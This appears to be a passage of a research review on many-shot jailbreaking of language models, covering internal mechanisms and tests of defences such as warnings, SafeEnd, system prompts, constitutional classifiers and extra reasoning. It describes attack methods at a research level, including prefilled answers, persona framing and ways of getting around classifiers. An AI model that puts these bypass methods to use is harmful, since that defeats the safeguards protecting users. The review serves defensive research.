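In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the distinction to three successful jailbreaks in the two models that Chen and colleagues used. They estimated the directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, and a second pair from the first 32 tokens of the models' answers. The table shows the results for a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

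| Attack | Harmfulness, before the answer | Refusal, before the answer | Both, during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | high | low | high |
| Rewriting by a second model | low | high | high |
| Disguising the request as code | low | low | moderate |

Jailbreaks therefore do not all work in the same way, and a many-shot attack could resemble any of the three. The rewriting attacks succeeded even though the model's refusal component was high, which is evidence against the idea that a model refuses whenever that component is high. Chua and colleagues suggest that signals that appear during the answer come too late to change it.

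They then fine-tuned the models so that both components would rise together on harmful requests. The average success rate of four attacks on Llama fell by a factor of 4.67. This drop fits the view that the attacks exploit a gap between recognition and refusal, but the training also taught the models to write refusals, which could explain part of the improvement.

### When the answer has already begun

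Attacks that write the opening of the model's reply show particularly clearly that a model can recognise a harmful request without refusing it. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied this attack in four models with 1.5 billion to 3.8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, an agreeing opening reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A classifier trained on the activations at the end of the prompt still gave the answered requests an average harm score of 0.975 out of 1. The opening could not have changed that score, because it comes after the prompt.

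Many-shot jailbreaking lacks this guarantee because the demonstrations come before the target request and can change how the model represents it. Kwon's interventions are still a useful guide to testing causes. Adding the harmfulness direction during the answer raised the refusal rate to 48%, compared with 14% for random directions of the same size. Replacing the whole activation at the start of the answer with an average harmful one raised it to 100%, but an average benign activation did the same, so the replacement had merely disrupted the attack.

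Kwon also tested a base model, which has no safety training. Blocking attention from the early part of the answer to its prewritten opening reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. The opening therefore works largely through the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text. Harmful demonstrations might exploit the same tendency, though they supply a pattern to continue rather than the beginning of the answer.

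### Task vectors and attention heads

Research on harmless tasks suggests how a model could carry such a pattern from the demonstrations to a new request. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) found in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* that a single vector computed from the examples often contains enough information for the model to perform the demonstrated task. To test this, researchers extract the vector from a prompt with examples and insert it while the model processes a new input without any (*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, 2025). The vector has captured the task if the model does about as well as it would with the examples, and better than it would with neither the examples nor the vector.

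How the vector arises is still unclear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a weighted sum of the demonstrations, much like the output of the averaging attention head in Anil and colleagues' model. A many-shot jailbreak could create a similar vector for "answer the request", but evidence from translation or classification does not show that it does.

A simpler possibility is that the model copies its examples. Halawi and others reported in 2024 that when classification examples have false labels, a model's middle layers still favour the correct answer, and the errors emerge in later layers. They traced part of the effect to late attention heads that copy the false labels. Disabling these heads reduced the errors.

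Copying whole answers cannot explain why harmful demonstrations on some subjects make a model answer a request on another, because the demonstrations don't contain the new answer. Copying a single word also cannot explain the results of the personality tests that Bigelow and colleagues used. The answer that matched the personality was "Yes" for half of the questions and "No" for the other half, so a model that always repeated one word would match only half the time. Attention heads could still copy something more abstract, such as the way an answer begins by agreeing.

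Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for attention heads that favour continuing a text or favour safety in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The attack they studied places an invitation to continue after the user's turn instead of inside it. They transplanted the activations of one head at a time between a refused and a successful prompt to find influential heads. They then disabled these heads to see whether harmful answers became more or less common.

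On AdvBench requests to Llama, the attack succeeded 16.0% of the time. Strengthening three safety heads fivefold lowered this to 4.4%, while strengthening three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. The opposite effects are expected, since Deng and colleagues classified the heads by their effect on the attack, but the size of the changes shows that a few heads can greatly alter the success rate.

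When asked to judge whether requests were harmful, Llama 2 identified 89.0% of the harmful ones with its safety heads intact and 51.5% with them disabled. Qwen identified 97.1% in both cases. The safety heads seem to support recognition of harm in Llama 2 and refusal in Qwen, so an attack that weakens such heads could stop one model from recognising harm and leave another able to recognise it but not refuse. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) found that several jailbreaks reduced the influence of safety heads in Llama 2, but many-shot attacks may affect different heads.

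### Persona directions

A change of character would be broader than a failure to refuse. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They subtracted the average activation across roles from the average activation for the model's normal assistant character. The resulting axis measures how close the model is to that character.

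Prompts that assigned a harmful persona produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same kinds of questions were asked alone. Pushing activations towards the assistant end of the axis significantly reduced harmful answers. In Qwen and Llama, keeping the activations' component along this axis from falling below a typical value cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four capability tests. The model's character therefore has a causal role in persona jailbreaks.

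It is less clear whether this axis would register a many-shot attack. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position depended mostly on the latest user message and that practical how-to questions kept it near the assistant end. Many harmful requests are how-to questions. The invented assistant in a many-shot jailbreak is usually competent and eager to help, and differs from the normal assistant mainly in never refusing, so a model could adopt that character without moving far along the axis. Distance from the normal assistant is also not the same as harmfulness. In Qwen, "angel" and "demon" were about equally far away, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

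Bigelow and colleagues came closer to the many-shot case by combining their personality demonstrations with a push along a persona direction. In their formula, the log-odds of the behaviour are the sum of a contribution from the demonstrations and one proportional to the strength of the push. Pushing towards the persona therefore reduces the number of demonstrations needed, and pushing away increases it. Their theory includes the assumption that demonstrations also move activations along the persona direction, but their behavioural results do not test this. The formula's accuracy does not prove it either, because the effects would also add up if two separate processes contributed independently to the final choice between "Yes" and "No".

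*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that strongly controlled misbehaviour after training on narrow harmful data. This agrees with Nadaf's results on fine-tuning, but both leave it unclear whether demonstrations in a prompt have a similar effect.

Liu and colleagues' experiments with reckless advice further complicate the persona explanation. They presented the advice either as the assistant's earlier answers or as the output of a software tool, with or without a request to continue in the same way. When asked to continue, Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the pattern in both cases, so for this model the advice did not have to appear as its own past behaviour. Grok 4.1 mostly did not follow the pattern when the advice came from a tool.

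### Which explanation the evidence favours

The best-supported explanation so far is that the model recognises the harm but does not refuse, although most of the evidence is indirect. Interventions on other attacks show that a model can recognise harm without refusing. Dai and Patel's results also suggest that susceptible models still distinguish harmful from harmless requests within a many-shot context, because compliance depended on which kind the demonstrations contained. However, that evidence concerns the demonstrated requests, and the model might still misjudge the target request.

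The drift that Chen and colleagues measured could mean that the model stops recognising harm, but only if their axes measure recognition rather than refusal. A change of character fits much of the behaviour and is compatible with a failure to refuse, because the new character could be why the model recognises harm but no longer refuses. The explanation may also differ between models, as Deng and colleagues' results for Llama 2 and Qwen suggest.

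To separate these possibilities, researchers could measure all three components in the same many-shot contexts, then restore one at a time to the value it has without demonstrations. Restoring the refusal component would reveal little, because adding it makes models refuse even harmless requests, such as questions about yoga. Restoring harm recognition or persona, which should act earlier, would be more informative. The simplest versions of the three explanations predict the following.

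| Explanation | Harmfulness component at the request | Restoring harmfulness | Restoring the normal persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model stops recognising harm | falls | refusals return | little effect |
| It recognises harm but does not refuse | stays high | nothing to restore | little effect |
| It adopts another character | may fall or stay high | little effect unless recognition also fell | refusals return |

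The persona direction would have to come from comparing, on harmless questions, a helpful assistant that refuses harmful requests with an equally helpful one that does not. Otherwise it might miss the relevant character or duplicate the refusal direction. Random directions of equal size would control for the disruption caused by any change of that size, and harmless target requests would show whether an intervention makes the model refuse everything. Benign demonstrations of the same length would separate the effect of harmful content from the effect of a long conversation.

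The effect of replacing activations also depends on the layer. In *Jailbreak Context Lingers*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI agents whose histories contained a jailbreak. They replaced activations that followed a neutral reminder with ones that followed a safety reminder. This had almost no effect in early and middle layers and the most effect at 96% to 98% of the model's depth. Changes so close to the output strongly influence the next word, so replacing activations there could bring back a refusal without showing which earlier step had failed.

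## Tests of defences applied when the model is used

Operators can defend a model without retraining it, by adding text to the prompt, checking inputs and outputs with a second model, or having the model reason for longer before it answers. These measures do not protect models with public weights, because anyone who runs such a model on their own hardware can omit them.

A short context window would be the simplest complete protection, but it would deprive every user of the benefits of long inputs, so Anil and colleagues preferred to look for another defence. Other defences can also make the model less useful to ordinary users, though to a lesser degree, and this matters as much as their effect on the attack.

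### Refusals and warnings around the attack

Anil and colleagues tested two kinds of added text on Claude 2.0. The first was Wei and colleagues' in-context defence. Anil's team recorded Claude 2.0's refusals of 20 harmful questions, checked them by hand and placed the same 20 question-and-refusal pairs in front of every attack.

The second defence added a warning paragraph before the attack and a one-line reminder after the target request. The paragraph said that the upcoming question might be a trick, though it might also be harmless, and that the model was free to refuse. The reminder told the model to reply only if doing so did not conflict with its principles.

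The test used 256 harmful questions and attacks with 8 to 205 demonstrations. At 205 demonstrations, the attack succeeded 61% of the time without a defence, 54% with the refusals and 2% (about five responses) with the warnings. The results were similar with fewer demonstrations.

The paper's main text gives these figures for the deception category alone, but its appendix describes questions from all four categories. The appendix is probably right. In the team's main experiments, 205 demonstrations produced harmful responses to 73% of deception requests but to an average of 59% across the four categories, which is much closer to 61%.

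The refusals' small effect is not surprising, since the harmful demonstrations outnumbered them ten to one and came between them and the target request. Anil and colleagues considered adding more refusals for longer attacks but judged it impractical to adjust a defence to the size of each attack. Chen and colleagues later found a similarly small effect on Llama-3.1-8B: ten examples of safe behaviour lowered the attack success rate on HarmBench requests from 63.5% to 55.0%.

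The warnings worked far better, but it is unclear from the experiment which of them was responsible. The reminder may have had most of the effect because it came after the request, where added text seems to have the most influence. Anil and colleagues also left the warnings' effect on ordinary use to later research. A model that has just read two warnings might refuse more harmless questions that sound dangerous.

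### One refusal after the request

Chen and colleagues' defence, SafeEnd, adds a single example after the target request. In it, a user asks how to bypass security checks and the assistant declines. The example is the same for every model and attack. The table shows the success rates of the many-shot attack with and without SafeEnd.

| Model | HarmBench, no defence | HarmBench, SafeEnd | AdvBench, no defence | AdvBench, SafeEnd |
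|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% | 74.8% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 3.5% | 43.5% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% | 10.1% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% | 10.2% | 4.0% |

The defence made a large difference to the two small open models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro already resisted about 90% of the attacks, so the defence had less room to help. In a separate test with 32 to 256 demonstrations, the attack success rate on the defended Llama model never rose above about 4%.

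Chen and colleagues also tested a modified many-shot attack and two attacks that escalate over a conversation. They report that SafeEnd lowered the average success rate on Llama across all four attacks and both sets of requests from 76.7% to 2.8%, although the eight figures in their table average 2.3%. MTSA and MUSE, two defences that fine-tune the model on multi-turn conversations, left average success rates of 33.3% and 30.3%. A filter for improbable text barely helped against the many-shot attack, which still had a 56.5% success rate on HarmBench.

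Qwen's results have an inconsistency like the one in Llama's, where the 63.5% may belong to either 32 or 64 demonstrations. Chen and colleagues label Qwen's 39.5% as the result for 32 demonstrations, but elsewhere they say its undefended rate rises from 22.0% at 32 demonstrations to 39.5% at 256. If 22.0% is correct for 32 demonstrations, SafeEnd lowered Qwen's rate at that length by about 18 points, half the reduction in the table.

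A more serious problem is that the model may be responding to the added example instead of the target request. If it repeats the example's refusal or comments on security, Llama Guard 3, the classifier that judged the responses, will score the response as safe. The defence has then worked in the sense that the attacker gets nothing useful, but the response would not show that the model had regained its ability to refuse the target request.

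The tests on harmless tasks are some evidence against this explanation. Llama's score on the mathematics problems in GSM8K fell only from 78.1 to 77.8 with SafeEnd. A model that usually responded to the added example would have failed most of these problems. However, a harmful request resembles the added example much more than a mathematics problem does, so the model could still confuse the request with the example in an attack. Reading a sample of its responses to attacks would show whether it does.

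The pattern of the remaining successes is also odd. With SafeEnd, the two escalation attacks had a success rate of exactly 0.0% in all 16 combinations of model, attack and request set, including one where the attack had always succeeded without the defence. The two many-shot attacks still succeeded 3.5% to 4.9% of the time on every model, whether the undefended rate was 10% or 96%. If these successes were refusals that the judge mistook for harmful answers, the same error should appear in the results for the escalation attacks.

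The measured drawbacks are small. SafeEnd added about 0.05 seconds to a 64-shot query on Llama, while the ten safe examples added 0.3 seconds. The next table shows how often the models wrongly refused harmless prompts from the XSTest and OKTest test sets.

| Defence | Llama, XSTest | Llama, OKTest | Qwen, XSTest | Qwen, OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 8.0% | 19.3% | 1.6% |
| SafeEnd | 9.2% | 8.4% | 19.7% | 3.2% |
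| MUSE (fine-tuning) | 28.0% | 17.0% | 25.6% | 11.6% |

Qwen's wrong refusals doubled on OKTest, but from a very low level. On these figures, SafeEnd is much less disruptive than fine-tuning with MUSE.

### Examples combined with a system prompt

Many operators put safety instructions in the system text at the start of the context. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether protective examples strengthen such instructions in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*. They compared a role prompt, which describes the model as a safe, helpful and harmless assistant, with a task prompt, which defines its task as giving helpful and safe responses. Both prompts also tell the model to refuse harmful requests. They added to each prompt either three harmless exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France, or three refusals of harmful requests.

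The attacks were six fixed jailbreak templates, mostly role-play and instructions not to refuse. None was a many-shot attack, so the results are only indirect evidence about many-shot jailbreaking. The table shows the share of responses to AdvBench requests combined with these templates that a judging model rated safe, and the change in percentage points when the researchers added examples.

| Model | Role prompt | + harmless | + refusals | Task prompt | + harmless | + refusals |
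|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-7B | 94.9% | +4.3 | +3.9 | 96.0% | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | +1.0 | −1.9 | 93.1% | +4.7 | −10.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 95.5% | −0.4 | +2.2 | 92.7% | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 94.6% | +0.6 | +4.5 | 96.5% | −21.2 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 90.8% | −5.0 | −13.2 | 77.4% | −4.9 | −15.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role prompts by up to 4.5 points and weaken task prompts by up to 21.2 points. Both figures come from Qwen-7B, but from different kinds of example. In that model, examples of refusals strengthened role prompts by 4.5 points and weakened task prompts by 13.6, while examples of harmless exchanges strengthened role prompts by 0.6 points and weakened task prompts by 21.2.

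It is doubtful that examples help role prompts. Wang and colleagues report average gains of 2.0 and 2.2 points for role prompts, and average losses of 6.6 and 8.7 points for task prompts. The losses are averages over all five models, but the gains leave out the reasoning model, which did badly. Over all five, harmless examples changed the safety of role prompts by +0.1 points and refusals by −0.9. Across four sets of requests, Wang and colleagues report small average losses for role prompts (0.6 and 0.9 points) and larger ones for task prompts (3.0 and 4.0). On average, examples therefore seem to do little for role prompts and to harm task prompts, but the effects differ widely between models.

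Wang and colleagues attribute the harm to attention. They argue that when an instruction of length L₀ shares the context with examples of length L_F, its share of the attention falls roughly as L₀/(L₀ + L_F). But the same applies to a role prompt, so the formula alone cannot explain why the examples weaken only task prompts. They add that examples of a safe assistant reinforce a role prompt, which is plausible but untested. The difference could also come from the wording, because the study used only one prompt of each type.

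The system prompts had a larger and more reliable effect than the examples. The role prompt raised the share of safe responses by 9 to 39 points in these five models, and the task prompt raised it by 6 to 25 points. An operator would gain more from writing a good system prompt than from adding examples to it. Neither prompt has been shown to remain effective when a hundred harmful demonstrations come between it and the request.

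### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A separate classifier can block an attack even if the main model complies with it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues describe such a system at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what is allowed and what is not. They had a model without safety training use these rules to write harmful and harmless requests and answers. They then varied this material through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak methods, and automatically generated further attacks, some with long contexts. They fine-tuned Claude models on the resulting data to act as classifiers.

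One classifier reads the prompt before the model answers. Another reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token, this output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the output if the estimate passes a threshold. It does not receive the prompt, so harmful demonstrations cannot influence it directly. Sharma and colleagues list many-shot jailbreaking among the attacks it mitigates.

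Human attackers first tested a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a single method that produced answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is far too much for a real product.

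Many-shot jailbreaking did not appear among the successful attacks, although some participants tried attacks with a few examples. This is only weak evidence that the classifiers stop many-shot jailbreaking, because participants had little reason to try a long attack if an easier one worked. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mostly exploited the grading system, for example with very long answers that happened to mention the right topics.

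An improved version was practical to deploy. It protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons, and the team tested it on automatically generated attacks that used methods absent from its training data. The attacks' success rate fell from 86% to less than 5%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the computation needed to run the model rose by 23.7%. The test drew on published attacks, including many-shot jailbreaking, but the 5% figure is for all the attacks combined, not for many-shot attacks alone.

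The narrow subject matter also limits the comparison with other defences. A classifier for chemical weapons would let through most of the harmful requests in many-shot experiments, which concern subjects such as deception, discrimination or ordinary crime. Extending the rules to those subjects would probably cause more false refusals, because the line between harmful and acceptable answers is less clear.

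Attackers later found ways around the pair of classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that some scattered a harmful request through harmless text, while others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt. The team responded with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it. To reduce computation, the team then added a lightweight first check that passes only suspicious conversations to the full classifier.

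In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the main model's internal activations. The main model already produces these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

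| System | Added computing cost, relative to the first | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the first system still added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, the last would add less than 1%. The fairer comparison for the last system's refusal rate of 0.05% is the 0.073% in the table. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, which makes the improvement look much larger.

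The gain in robustness is less certain than the table suggests, because the last rate is based on a single vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none.

The new design may also bring back a weakness to many-shot attacks. The old output classifier received only the answer, but the exchange classifier reads the conversation and the probe reads activations shaped by it, so a long series of demonstrations could in principle affect either one. The demonstrations might equally make the attack easier to detect. Cunningham and colleagues' tests of the probe on recorded attacks cannot settle this for long contexts, because they cut the conversations to 20,000 tokens, enough for about 59 demonstrations at the 340 tokens each in Anil and colleagues' longest prompts.

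### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an operator can adjust how much they reason. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning protects OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. The models had not been trained against the many-shot attack, and the prompts did not warn them about it.

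Most of the many-shot tests used mathematics. The model received a problem and a marked section of text that it was told to ignore. The attacker filled that section with examples of wrong answers that followed a pattern, such as always answering 42 or adding 1 to the correct result. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more.

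In one version, where the examples gave the correct answer multiplied by seven, a little more reasoning helped the attacker, probably because the model needed some to work out the pattern and apply it. With still more reasoning, the attack failed.

These tests resemble prompt injection more than a jailbreak. The correct answer was unambiguous and the instructions told the model to disregard the examples, so a model that reasoned carefully had enough information to resist them. With a harmful request, however, the model has to judge whether answering would break its rules.

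The results for harmful requests were less clear. The many-shot attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original requests and up to 25% on a rephrased set, and more reasoning did not clearly lower either rate. Zaremba and colleagues read the cases more closely and found many ambiguous, because it was hard to tell whether an answer gave only general information or enough detail to enable harm. The low rate on the original requests also left little room for improvement.

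Wang and colleagues found that turning on reasoning made two small models more vulnerable. Under the six jailbreak templates, 75.6% of Qwen3-8B's responses were safe without reasoning and 52.0% with it. For Pangu-7B, the share fell from 84.3% to 42.1%. The researchers suggest that each step of reasoning is another opportunity for the attack to influence the model.

Part of the Pangu result may come from how the judge scored responses. With reasoning switched on and no attack, 86.2% of Pangu's responses were refusals but only 75.0% were safe, so at least 11% counted as both refusals and unsafe. This could happen if the model produced harmful material in its reasoning before refusing. Qwen3-8B shows no such gap in the same test, so its decline is harder to attribute to scoring.

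Zaremba and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning in OpenAI models built for it, while Wang and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Reasoning may help only if a model has learned to apply its safety rules while it reasons, and OpenAI's models may have learned this better. Wang and colleagues also didn't test many-shot attacks, so there is no good evidence yet that more reasoning either helps or hurts when a many-shot attack makes a harmful request.

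### Attackers who adapt

A defence that stops a fixed attack may fail once attackers know about it and change their approach. The many-shot tests described here mostly used attacks designed for undefended models. Anil and colleagues placed their warnings around the standard attack, and Zaremba and colleagues describe their many-shot attack as static. Some of the other attacks on SafeEnd adjust to a model's replies during a conversation, but they were not designed to defeat that defence. Chen and colleagues call for tests with more adaptive attackers.

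Such tests matter especially for defences that use fixed text. The warnings and the SafeEnd example are short, and Chen and colleagues have published theirs in full. An operator can change the wording if attackers learn to counter it, but nobody has tested how much protection remains after the change.

The classifiers have faced much more determined attackers. Sharma and colleagues told the participants how the system worked and which of their answers had counted as successes. Cunningham and colleagues ran similar programmes, including an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version. No participant found a method that got the model to answer all eight questions in sufficient detail. Experts outside the programme found such methods for the two-stage version without the probe, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

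Zaremba and colleagues also used adaptive attackers, though not for many-shot jailbreaking. Forty people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but the three levels in between differed little. An automated attacker that learned from its failures usually succeeded on harmful requests within a few attempts at every level. Zaremba and colleagues blame the scoring for this, because the attacker often removed the harmful intent from a request and then received credit for a legitimate answer.

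Attackers can also try to make a model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues combined 64 demonstrations with a prompt meant to do this, and o1-preview resisted the attack much better than o1-mini. They point out that operators can watch for unusually short reasoning.

### Prompts with many useful examples

A defence could also weaken ordinary in-context learning, and most capability tests would not detect this. Chen and colleagues tested SafeEnd on mathematics, science and long documents and found only small losses, but none of those tests requires a model to learn a new task from a hundred examples.

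SafeEnd could plausibly interfere with such a task. If a user supplied 100 labelled film reviews and a new review to label, SafeEnd would add a refusal about computer security, in a completely different format, at the point where examples tend to have the most influence. The model might ignore this refusal, as it apparently does after a mathematics problem, but the refusal could disrupt more when the user's examples are the only instructions. A reminder in plain language, like the one Anil and colleagues used, would probably interfere less because it does not look like another example.

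More reasoning might also make a model less likely to follow examples that the user wants it to follow. The mathematics tests cannot show whether this happens, because the model was right to ignore the examples in those tests.

Classifiers leave the prompt unchanged, so they should not affect what the model learns from it unless they block the request. But they could obstruct people who have a good reason to include harmful text. A content moderator might show a model dozens of labelled harmful messages so that it can recognise others. Sharma and colleagues did something similar when they gave 32 examples from their training data to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used it as a comparison classifier. An input filter that blocked every long list of harmful examples would block both uses.

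A direct test would give the defended model tens or hundreds of harmless examples of a task it cannot perform without them, and compare its accuracy with the undefended model's. A second version could use labelled harmful messages as the examples and end with a harmless classification task.

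## Evidence from deployed and frontier models

Few many-shot experiments have used current commercial models. The main public source on how those models resist jailbreaks is the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its capabilities and safety tests.

### Jailbreak tests in system cards

The robustness section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of two kinds of jailbreak, neither many-shot. One test uses a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to break earlier GPT models, covering biological, violent and cybersecurity harms. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had produced none of Astra's training data, so the test also measures resistance to less familiar attacks. In the other test, attackers talk to the model over several turns and adjust their strategy to its answers. OpenAI ran both tests without the classifiers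 that protect the model in production.

The multi-turn test is strict because Astra passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n of an attacker's attempts. A model with a 1% chance of failing each independent attempt would pass 90% of the time with 10 attempts but only 37% with 100. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessors.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI built this set the same way as the fixed prompts in the system card, the comparison overstates the progress, because the attacks were aimed specifically at the older models.

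A model that resists jailbreaking in a real conversation may still fail when the attacker invents the conversation. When a model refuses during a real conversation, its refusal stays in the context, and Chen and colleagues found that a single recent refusal can almost stop an attack. In a many-shot jailbreak, the attacker writes the assistant's earlier replies and leaves out refusals.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Claude Fable 5.1 and the earlier Fable 5 have no heading for many-shot jailbreaking. Their headings on long context concern capabilities. Anthropic may still include many-shot attacks in broader tests.

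One test of Fable 5.1 comes a little closer to using an edited history. An automated attacker can call the protected model up to 400 times while pursuing a goal such as encrypting a victim's files. When the safeguards block the attacker, it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, which removes the failed exchange from the context, although the model still writes all of its own replies. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5 in this test.

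The most relevant result is about prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. Anthropic found that Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, was somewhat more vulnerable to these attacks than other recent Claude models. Although a model could resist in-context demonstrations but not prefilling, or the reverse, the result is a reason not to assume that each new model will be harder to influence with invented assistant text.

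Developers also choose which tests to publish. VentureBeat describes an outside evaluation of GPT-5.2, a model that OpenAI has since replaced, in which the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% in multi-turn scenarios. OpenAI's system card for the model had no equivalent figures. So if a system card has no many-shot result, the developer may not have run the test, may have included it in a larger one, or may have decided not to report it.

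### Plain demonstrations on GPT-5.4

In *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, independent researchers Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026) gave GPT-5.4 examples of harmful questions with compliant answers and recorded an attack success rate of 0%. They conclude that developers have hardened frontier models against raw demonstrations like these.

That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. Polyakov and Kuznetsov made 50 attempts per condition, using five harmful requests ten times each. By the statistical method they use elsewhere in the paper, zero successes in 50 independent attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. Repeating five requests also gives less information than trying 50 different ones.

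The researchers probably used too few examples to draw any conclusions about many-shot jailbreaking. They started their series of experiments from a prompt with six examples, three of them harmless. Wei and colleagues' attack on GPT-4 also had almost no effect with five demonstrations, but usually succeeded with fifteen.

The prompt format may also have helped the model resist the attack. Polyakov and Kuznetsov put the whole attack in a single user message, without invented assistant turns. Ackerman and Panickssery found that Llama-3.1-8B resisted harmful questions much better when the dialogue lacked the model's real role markers.

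GPT-5.4 did give harmful answers when Polyakov and Kuznetsov presented similar material differently, so the zero result for one form of the attack does not measure the model's general resistance to examples.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. Their text attacks on GPT-5.4 did succeed with eight harmful demonstrations, and succeeded more often when the demonstrations covered several categories of harm. The model may have answered some of the requests anyway, but that cannot explain why changing the demonstrations raised the success rate. The two studies used different requests and prompts, and either difference could explain why their results conflict.

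The evidence of resistance to long attacks is better for GPT-OSS-20B, whose compliance stayed low with up to 128 demonstrations. But it is a much smaller model with public weights, and OpenAI may train its commercial models differently.

### Access and safeguards

A model's exposure to jailbreaking can depend on how people access it. The Anthropic and OpenAI APIs accept invented assistant messages, whereas consumer applications usually do not.

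Anthropic's newer models reject half-written answers, which blocks the usual method of prefill attack. This does not stop many-shot jailbreaking, which uses complete messages. Rejecting complete messages as well would prevent developers from resuming a conversation that began on another system.

Developers using the API can also leave out the system prompt that the provider uses in its own application. Anthropic measured the effect of this on direct harmful requests, without jailbreaks, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The table shows how often each model handled harmful requests safely and how often it refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The API tests used no system prompt, and neither set of tests included Anthropic's additional production safeguards.

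| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, interface | Harmful requests handled safely, Claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, interface | Harmless requests refused, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The system prompt reduced Fable 5.1's unsafe responses from 5.3% to 0.5%, but the model also refused a few more harmless requests. The 5.3% figure may overstate how unsafe the model is, because Anthropic graded strictly. For example, many of the responses it counted as unsafe discouraged drug use but included practical details meant to reduce harm.

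It is uncertain how much of this protection would survive a many-shot attack, in which the demonstrations come between the system prompt and the target request. Refusal examples at the start of the context did little to stop such attacks, but a system prompt contains explicit instructions, which models learn to give special weight.

Filters outside the model also affect whether a jailbreak succeeds. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Fable is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A jailbreak that fails on Fable could therefore succeed on Mythos, although the weights are identical.

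When a classifier in Fable 5 detects a cybersecurity request, the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8. An attack on Fable 5 can therefore fail because the main model refuses, a filter intervenes or a less capable model answers. A single success rate for the whole system does not separate these causes. It is the right figure for estimating what an attacker could get from the product, but it is weak evidence of what the main model has learned.

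Fable 5's new classifiers also cover only some subjects, namely cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work on developing frontier AI. Evidence that they stop cyberattacks does not apply to subjects such as deception or discrimination. There, resistance to a many-shot attack would depend more on the model's own training and the system prompt.

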